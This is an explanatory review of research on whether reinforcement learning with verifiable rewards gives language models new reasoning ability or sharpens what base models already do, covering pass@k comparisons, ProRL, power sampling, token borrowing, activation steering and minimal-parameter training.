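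Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, over up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as before. On CoT-pass@k the trained model kept a clear lead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The lead was largest on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended. The difference was less apparent on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model soon solved most problems with sound reasoning. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva and DAPO-32B's training data, which contained only maths problems with whole-number answers.

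These results weaken the claim that the base model's lead on AIME reflects broader reasoning. They don't show that the base model lacked the reasoning, because a lower curve can still rise with more attempts. The judge also rejects incomplete solutions, so a model that skips steps scores worse than one that writes out the same argument. Part of what the model learned in training may be to write out its arguments.

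Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose half of the attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which does so 20% of the time. GRPO then gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +0.7 and unsound ones about −0.7, so it favours sound reasoning on average, though it still reinforces individual lucky guesses. The argument fails on problems where a faulty habit leads to the right answer more often than sound reasoning does. Even where it holds, the improvement can be slow. After 180 steps of their training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

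### Algorithms, training length and distillation

To test whether the crossing curves reflected a poor choice of algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO (a GRPO variant that skips problems whose attempts all succeed or all fail). They used 2,000 competition problems for training and kept 821 for testing. The base model solved 10.2% of the test problems with one attempt and 69.1% with 256. The six trained models solved between 23.8% and 28.1% with one attempt, and between 67.0% and 69.7% with 256. Perfect sharpening would have raised the one-attempt score to the base model's 256-attempt score of about 69%, and every algorithm fell more than 40 points short of that.

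Longer training widened the gap between reliability and coverage. The GRPO run gave these scores:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. Most of the later gain was therefore specific to problems the model had practised, and the loss of coverage may come partly from overtraining on a small set. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model, which in theory preserves the model's variety, left the one-attempt score about the same and lowered the score at 128 attempts.

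Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, did not maintain such a lead across all values of k.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by reinforcement learning with DAPO. Within 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks. The DAPO-trained model solved more than the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 but fewer on the other four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than imitation with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%). *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with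 Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points to a similar pattern in other studies, in which training on a teacher's solutions supplies knowledge and reinforcement learning then selects among what the model has learned.

The distillation results show that training can give a small base model something it lacks, but they don't show how the teacher acquired it. The small model learned to imitate R1's solutions, which could have come from R1's much larger base model or from its extensive reinforcement learning.

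### Prolonged training on puzzles

The best-known evidence against pure sharpening is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which NVIDIA published in 2025. Its developers reported that the starting model never solved some puzzles, however many attempts it made, while the trained model solved them every time. They suggested that earlier studies had trained models too briefly and on too narrow a range of problems.

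*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the model. It has 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from R1's solutions before reinforcement learning began. The roughly 136,000 training problems were 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles of 96 kinds, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 tests of instruction following. Training ran in eight stages and took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs.

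They kept a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, which let the model move further from where it started. The theoretical optimum for a fixed reference therefore doesn't describe this run. Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on the puzzles.

Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model put its answers in a box, as is usual for maths problems, instead of between the tags that the puzzles required, so it failed even simple algebra and arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues, whose team includes four of ProRL's authors, retested the first released version, they removed much of this formatting problem by clarifying the instructions and accepting answers in other formats. They also allowed up to 16,384 attempts.

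| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Most attempts tested | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12.0% | 96.0% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| BoxNet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| One-dimensional ARC | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
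| Leg counting | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |

Wu and colleagues give full curves for 15 tasks. Given many attempts, the starting model caught up with the trained model on nine of them and overtook it on three. The trained model kept its lead on BoxNet, one-dimensional ARC and colouring graphs with 20 vertices. On the graph-colouring task, the trained model did far better with one attempt, but the starting model still solved 90% of the problems in 4,096 attempts. Most of what looked like new ability was therefore a very large increase in how often the model found solutions that the starting model could already produce.

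The leads may last because the puzzles are unfamiliar. Textbooks explain graph colouring, but pretraining text is unlikely to contain many computer-generated instances with solutions in the required form. One-dimensional ARC asks for the hidden rule that turns one row of digits into another, and BoxNet requires an answer in a strict data format. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could perform each operation but rarely combined them without a mistake, and that training made it combine them reliably. Their larger benchmark comparison loosely fits this idea. The starting model had never solved 3.6% of the non-mathematics problems that the second released version solved, compared with 0.7% of the mathematics problems.

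But unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict the result. The trained model lost coverage on leg counting and family relationships, which are also computer-generated puzzles. Liu and colleagues found other puzzle categories on which it often made no meaningful progress. They attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge and suggest that the model would first need more examples to learn from. This is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has but struggles to teach new ones.

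### Making harder problems learnable

Even a long training run gets no signal from a problem on which every attempt fails. In their June 2026 study, Cai and colleagues added a few teacher solutions before each round of GRPO and also chose the problems for each round by difficulty. They measured how many attempts the current model needed to solve each of about 1,950 maths problems, and sorted the problems into five bands, from those it solved at once to those it failed 256 times.

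A group of attempts is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the success rate is 50%. Training only on unsolved problems would mostly produce groups with no successes, so Cai and colleagues usually mixed in problems that the model solved within a few or a few dozen attempts. Practice on these can make successes on harder problems common enough to learn from. After each round, they sorted the problems again and could shift training toward harder ones.

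Across five models and three maths benchmarks, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. There were similar gains on the training problems, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially failed 113 in 256 attempts but could solve 77 of those after three rounds.

The study doesn't show how much of this came from the choice of problems, because each round also included between 20 and 43 teacher solutions, and Cai and colleagues did not test the same schedule without them. Ordinary GRPO, which they used for comparison, gave inconsistent results. It lowered Llama's score on MATH500 with 256 attempts from 73.6% to 55.4%, but it raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the full method's 33.3%.

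Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues relied on to judge AIME solutions, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. The test may have cut off its long answers or parsed them incorrectly. If so, some of the improvement could come from shorter or better formatted answers.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of k. In the dice task, ProRL's starting model solved none of the problems in four attempts, 36% in 256 and all of them in 8,192. The trained model solved them all in 32. A researcher who stopped at 256 would report that training had made most of the problems solvable, while one who continued to 8,192 would report sharpening. In leg counting, the trained model was slightly ahead at 64 attempts and 10 points behind at 1,024.

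The result also depends on how hard the problems are. If the starting model solves every problem within the allowed attempts, training can't add to its coverage. New successes should appear mostly on problems that the starting model is unlikely to solve within those attempts but solves often enough to provide a training signal.

The problem area matters too, but gains can extend beyond the area used in training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on maths problems alone raised pass@k in programming, and that the trained models solved programming problems that their starting models had not. The gain in pass@k was greater for the weaker of two starting models. Skills that carry over between subjects could explain this. But such leads may disappear with more attempts. According to Wen and colleagues, the earlier AceReason-Nemotron study found a persistent lead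 on the latest LiveCodeBench problems at up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues gave the 7B version 2,048 attempts, and the starting model solved 64.1% of the problems against the trained model's 63.4%. The studies may also have used different settings.

The length of training alone can't explain the conflict. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO on maths problems, and its score on olympiad problems with 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. ProRL used much longer training, far more varied problems, and resets. Of 3,404 benchmark problems, its second released version still failed 175 that the starting model had solved, and solved only 48 new ones. Varied training data may slow the loss of coverage, but no experiment has isolated its effect from those of the resets and the longer training.

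Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If two identical models each solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves it and the same chance that only the second does. This kind of chance affects gains and losses equally, so it can't explain a net loss. Lucky guessing can explain one, because it favours the model with more varied answers. Uniform guessing over 8,192 attempts would solve almost every AIME problem, and 26 of the 163 losses of the first ProRL version came from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall in which a model can try many names and dates. The programming losses are harder to explain by guessing. On one set of LiveCodeBench problems, the same model lost 21 and gained 10.

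The evidence for sharpening is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming at the scale tested. Results on some puzzles suggest that training can also lead a model to combine skills in ways the starting model almost never does. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most had 14 billion or fewer.

### Finding the good attempt

In all these comparisons, researchers could identify a correct attempt because they already had the answer or a set of unit tests. An open research problem has no known answer to check against. Suppose a base model produces a correct proof once in 2,048 attempts, and a mathematician needs an hour to check each one. Finding a correct proof would take the mathematician about a year of full-time work on average. With a trained model that succeeds half the time, it would take about two hours. The two models could have identical pass@k scores at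 a large enough k, even though only the trained model would be useful to the mathematician.

An imperfect automatic checker doesn't remove the difference, because the checker has to be more accurate when correct proofs are rarer. Suppose it accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. If a model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, about 5% of the accepted proofs would be correct, compared with 99% for a model that succeeds half the time.

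A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof almost without error if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, so many attempts can be worth making. Someone still has to state the problem correctly in that language. For an experiment in biology or a new explanation in physics, checking one attempt can take months of laboratory work, so an ability that appears once in thousands of attempts would remain out of reach.

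## Changing how a base model generates, without training it

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's own good answers more frequent, sampling better from the base model should achieve much the same result without training. If the model's own probabilities could guide the sampling, this method wouldn't need a checker either.

Chain-of-thought decoding was an early method of this kind. The usual practice was greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) also let models continue from other likely tokens, and found that these continuations often contained step-by-step reasoning that the prompt had not asked for. The models also tended to be more confident in their final answers after such reasoning, so confidence could help identify which continuations to trust.

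### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, turned the sharpening explanation into a recipe. Instead of drawing answers with the base model's probability p, they tried to draw them in proportion to p raised to a power:

new probability ∝ p(whole answer)^α

At α = 4, the value that worked best, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The formula contains no reward, so it helps only if the model already gives right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

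Lowering the temperature to 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so separately for each token. In a small example adapted from Karan and Du, an answer has two tokens, and the model gives AB a probability of 40%, BA 30% and BB 30%. The first token is B 60% of the time, and a temperature of 1/4 raises that to 84%. The power distribution instead raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power. AB gets a weight of 0.4^4 = 0.0256, against 0.0162 for the other two together, so the first token is A 61% of the time. Power sampling thus favours a step that leads to one likely continuation over a step that leads to several less likely ones, which helps when a likely-looking step tends to lead to a bad answer.

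Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because that would mean adding up the weights of all possible answers. Comparing two given answers is easy, however, and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm needs only such comparisons. It builds a Markov chain, a series of versions in which each depends only on the one before:

1. The base model extends its answer by a block of 192 tokens, at a temperature of 1/4.
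2. The program picks a random position in the answer so far, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest.
3. The new version replaces the old one with probability min(1, r), where r = [p(new)/p(old)]^4 × [q(old)/q(new)]. Here q is the probability that the rewriting step produces a given version. The second factor corrects for the model's habit of proposing likely versions more often.
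4. After ten such trials, the program moves on to the next block.

With N trials per block, T tokens per answer and B tokens per block, this takes about N × T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. The factor grows with answer length, so a 6,500-token answer would take about 85 times as many tokens at the same settings. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, replaced the Markov chain with short trial continuations, which made generation only 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than normal. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) kept the chain but began each rewrite where the model was most uncertain about the next token.

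Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on MATH. GPQA, one of their tests, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
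| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

On the Qwen model, power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which GRPO's training had not covered. With many attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it also solved more problems than GRPO and as many as the base model. But low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500. Power sampling also beat GRPO by a wide margin on Phi-3.5-mini, a model already trained to follow instructions, but this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general because that GRPO run barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

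### Why power sampling works when it does

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the samplers do not get near the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. At high α, Karan and Du's chain rarely accepts a rewrite unless it raises the probability, so it moves to a probable answer and stays there. A variant called Power-SMC develops many partial answers at once and copies the promising ones. In one run with 64 partial answers, the final answers had only six distinct beginnings.

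If the samplers work only by finding probable text, a simpler search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-N without a checker, generating several answers at low temperature and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% at low temperature, 67.2% with best-of-N and 70.6% with Power-SMC. Best-of-N achieved 89% of Power-SMC's gain over ordinary sampling, but only about half of its gain over low temperature. A version that kept the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens reached 70.0%.

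Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution closely, to test whether the target itself was good. An instruction-trained Qwen model trained this way scored 78.4% on MATH-500, higher than with any sampler, but the base model collapsed into very short answers. Each additional token lowers an answer's probability, so the power distribution favours short answers. The samplers avoid this problem only because they don't match the distribution closely.

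Sharpening can also reduce majority-vote accuracy. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, observed drops of up to 18.5 points even where power sampling had moved probability toward correct solutions overall. They attribute the drops to the loss of moderately probable solutions. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through ten different solutions, each with a probability of 4.5%, and one wrong answer through a single solution with a probability of 30%. The right answer wins an ordinary vote by 45% to 30%. When each solution's probability is raised to the fourth power, the wrong solution has almost 200 times the combined weight of the ten right ones.

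### Power sampling on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these explanations on one model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on roughly 17,000 maths problems and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised the share of correct attempts from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generated text and measured how much of this gain each change recovered.

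On MATH-500, power sampling gained between 2.4 and 3.5 points on three base models, which is 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning gained. These figures are far below Karan and Du's 25 points, probably because Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already brings part of the benefit. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain:

| Model, AIME year | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
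|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Language models assign high probability to repetitive text, so a search for probable text can get stuck in it. The method also failed on a model trained only on text from before 1900. These results fit the formula's starting condition. Finding the base model's most probable solutions helps on problems of moderate difficulty, where those solutions are often right. On hard problems they are often wrong, and sharpening makes the model repeat its mistakes more consistently.

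### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues next added the trained model to the generation process. At every step, both models are given the same text, and the program compares their most likely next tokens. If the tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program writes the trained model's most likely token, and the base model continues from there.

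The program took about 4% of all tokens from the trained model, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. This increase was 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. The trained model's tokens changed much more than 4% of the text, because everything the base model wrote afterwards depended on them. The average AIME answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

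Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had found a similar effect in larger models and tested it in both directions. They swapped tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, wherever the models' predictions differed by more than a set amount. Using 38 tokens per answer from the weaker version, SimpleRL, raised the base model's score on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, which matched SimpleRL. Using about 280 tokens from the stronger version, trained with DAPO, raised it from 8% to over 44%. Putting about 173 of the base model's tokens into the DAPO model's answers lowered its score to the base model's level. The larger improvement required more swaps, but these were still less than a tenth of the tokens in the combined answers.

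The combination of models also kept more variety. On the 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues measured how many each system solved within 256 attempts:

| Qwen3-4B | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

With 256 attempts, the base model caught up with the trained one, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and the combination scored higher than both. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance (confidence interval −0.3 to 10.7 points), unlike its lead over the trained model (0.8 to 11.0 points). Drawing 92% of complete answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model matched the combination's one-attempt score but reached only 61.5% with 256 attempts, so mixing the models within an answer made a difference.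 The comparison uses equal numbers of attempts, but each combined attempt requires running both models at every step. The result suggests that the choices a model learns through reinforcement learning are more widely useful than the trained model's own coverage implies, and that the lost coverage may be a side effect of training that can be separated from those choices.

### The opening word

Every combined answer on AIME began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues tried supplying only that word and letting the base model write the rest. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Tokens borrowed later in the answer added another 5.2 points, mostly because of which tokens the trained model chose. When the program started with "Alright" and then used the base model's most likely token wherever the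 two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on easier problems. Starting Olmo-3-7B's response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting Qwen3-14B's response with "Alright," raised its score from 72% to 87%. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of these openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

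Wang and colleagues found the openings without using a trained model or any correct answers. They listed the 20 openings the base model was most likely to write, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 problems, and chose the opening whose continuations agreed most often on the final answer. The improvement is strong evidence of latent ability because a short search using only the base model was enough to produce it. Longer answers don't explain the improvement, because some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored below the base model's normal level.

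The two studies differ in how much of the gain an opening recovers, but they used different problems and different amounts of training. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen model for 300 steps on MATH, while Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for 460 steps on a different set and tested it on AIME. An opening word may match light training on familiar problems but leave most of the gap open on hard ones. The effect also depends on the base model, as Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

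The effect comes from the training data. In the last part of pretraining, called mid-training, Olmo's developers used a more selective mixture of text that included synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions generated by language models), 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mixture and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. The retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its answers started with "Chicken", while a model trained the same way on unedited text scored 2.4% with that opening. A similar edit made "Think duck duck goose" about as effective an instruction as "Think step by step".

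Olmo was a "base model" in the sense that it had not been through reinforcement learning, but it had been trained on long solutions written by other models during mid-training, so some of the reasoning that "Okay" brings out may have come from them. The word already improved accuracy before mid-training, which suggests that those solutions were not the only source of the reasoning.

### Rules for inserting "Wait"

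Reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking or revising a step. Zhang and colleagues' trained model used the word 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. If this habit produced the later gains, adding the word to the base model's output by rule should help. One rule inserted "Wait" when the base model began a new section straight after a formula. Another inserted "Re", the start of words such as "Re-check", at similar places.

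| Change to the base model's answers | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Forced "Wait" | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Forced "Re" | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Both | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| "Re" made more likely | 8.5% | 24.2% |

Inserting "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens gave 6.3% accuracy, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Opening with "Alright" and then forcing "Wait"s lowered accuracy to 0.3%. Wang and colleagues also found that position mattered when they inserted "Okay" into Olmo's answers. Inserting it in the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it in the third to sixth lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

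Reflective words were also a small share of the tokens the base model borrowed. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, 75% were ordinary rewording, and under 3% were opening words, "Wait" or "Re". The rules they tested were crude, so a rule that recognised when a check was needed might still work.

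### Steering the base model's activations

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), tests this idea inside the network. It concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already had.

Researchers used a small auxiliary network to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). For each kind, they learned a vector that could be added to the base model's activations to push it toward the reasoning model's next token. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever its next token differed from the reasoning model's, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add and another small network to set its strength.

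For four models trained directly with reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on average, while changing the activations at only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models distilled from R1's solutions, it recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that a model learns new ways of reasoning by imitating a teacher, whereas reinforcement learning coordinates the ones it already has. In control experiments on two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

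On MATH-500, steering recovered 95% of the gap for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 50% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60% for the largest, with 32 billion. The smallest model had gained 9 points from reinforcement learning and the largest 35. Steering recovered only about 20% of the gap across the benchmarks for QwQ-32B, which learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Many strong reasoning models combine these two kinds of training, so the 76% average may not apply to them. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could mean that their method failed to find the right vectors, rather than that the base model lacked the reasoning.

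### What the trained model contributes

Power sampling and the search for an opening word use only the base model, so any gain shows what that model could already do with that much computation. Token replacement and steering also use the trained model throughout the answer. A chess novice who lets a grandmaster choose one move in 25 will win more games, but those wins don't show that the novice could have found the moves. Similarly, these experiments show that training made a small, local change and that the base model can continue well from the trained model's choices, but not that it could have made those choices itself.

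Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, used so sparingly, cannot carry enough information to produce right answers by themselves. The numbers alone don't establish this, because choosing among ten vectors at 30 places can convey about 100 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10 bits. The vectors represent broad kinds of reasoning, so they are unlikely to encode an answer, but they convey information from the trained model about what to do next.

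The base model can supply part of that judgement. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to find the places where reinforcement learning changes the predictions most, using only the base model's probabilities and the position in the text. It ranked such a place above an ordinary one about 97% of the time. Choosing the right token there is harder, though the base model usually gives it a reasonable chance. Meng and colleagues found that where the two models' predictions differed substantially, the DAPO model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, but in about 5% of cases the base model had given it a probability below 1%. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Akgül, Kannan and colleagues matched reinforcement learning with a very small weight update based on the base model's own attempts, which suggests that those attempts contain enough information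 to learn many of these choices.

Whether the base model could have produced the answer depends on how many of the borrowed choices were necessary. Many were probably interchangeable with the base model's own wording. If ten were necessary and the base model made each correctly half the time, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If thirty were necessary, it would succeed about once in a billion. In both cases, the borrowed tokens could make up a few percent of the text. For many AIME problems, the number of necessary choices is probably small, since the base model solved as many problems as the trained model within 256 attempts, though some of those successes may be lucky guesses.

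## How little training is enough

Token replacement and steering both need a trained model available while the base model writes. Another way to look for latent ability is to train the model in the ordinary way, but as little as possible. If a tiny amount of training produces a large gain, the argument goes, the training can hardly have taught the skill, because it did not contain enough information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts a limit on that information. In RLVR, the model generates the attempts itself, so only the rewards provide new information, and a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt.

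### One training problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, ran GRPO on a single maths problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. Training on the best problem they found raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. The average over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full set.

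Another problem, finding the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, worked almost as well. The base model could already do every step except, sometimes, the final cube root. It gave the correct value, 12.7, in 57.8% of attempts, although the answer key listed 12.8.

The training used a substantial amount of computation, with 1,024 attempts per step and about 2,000 steps, or two million attempts, in the longest runs. But every reward came from comparing an answer with the same number, so all the rewards together could give the model no more information than that number. The model solved its one problem almost every time within 100 steps, and its scores on other problems kept rising long afterwards.

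Much of the gain came from finishing answers properly. Before training, the model put a final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, raised the score by about 29 points. But a second model that ignored the boxes judged 35.8% of responses correct before training on the sail problem and 74.6% after it, so the boxes themselves don't explain the gain. A prompt could produce much of the same improvement without training. When Wang, Yang and colleagues showed the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B the sail problem with a model-written solution, its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after one-problem training.

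The effect was smaller on other benchmarks and models. Training on the sail problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 4.6% to 7.1%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 5 points on MATH-500 from the same problem, compared with 2.4 points from the full training set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen maths problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

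### A thousand worked solutions

Imitation can also work with little data. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with chains of thought from a Google reasoning model. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they also extended its reasoning by adding "Wait" where it would have stopped. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues (2025) reached 57.1% on the same test by fine-tuning on 817 solutions. They argued that a model whose pretraining already covers the mathematics needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it.

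These results are weaker evidence of latent ability than the one-problem result because, as in other distillation, the student may learn new methods from the solutions. A thousand long solutions can contain millions of tokens. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had also already had instruction training, so some of the ability the solutions brought out could have come from that rather than from pretraining.

### Thirteen parameters

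A third approach limits how much of the network can change. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed noticeably. Training those parameters alone produced nearly the same model. But 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 350 million parameters, which is enough to hold plenty of new knowledge.

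Morris and colleagues went much further, freezing the network and training only a handful of numbers shared across its layers. Each number sets the strength of a fixed random pattern that recombines the strongest directions in the existing weight matrices. Training 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. With the same 13 numbers, training the model to imitate solutions brought the score to only 83%. Morris and colleagues argue that imitation makes a model store every detail of a solution, relevant or not, while rewards reinforce what matters.

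The starting score of 76% seems to understate what the model could do. In a second set of experiments, which used a different training and testing setup, the same model began at 88.2% on GSM8K and 13 parameters took it to 91.8%. These experiments also covered harder tests:

| Parameters trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: six-test average | AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: six-test average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
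| None | 40.3% | 3.3% | 37.2% | 13.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 16.0% | – | – |
| 196 | 53.2% | 16.7% | 43.7% | 20.0% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 16.7% | 52.8% | 26.7% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| All (7.6 billion) | 55.2% | 20.0% | 59.5% | 40.0% |

The smallest updates worked best on the model that had already had instruction training. Training just 13 parameters gave that model two thirds of the gain from full training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not had instruction training, got only 29% of the gain from full training with 196 parameters and 80% with about 100,000. Even then, it solved three fewer AIME 2024 problems than the fully trained version.

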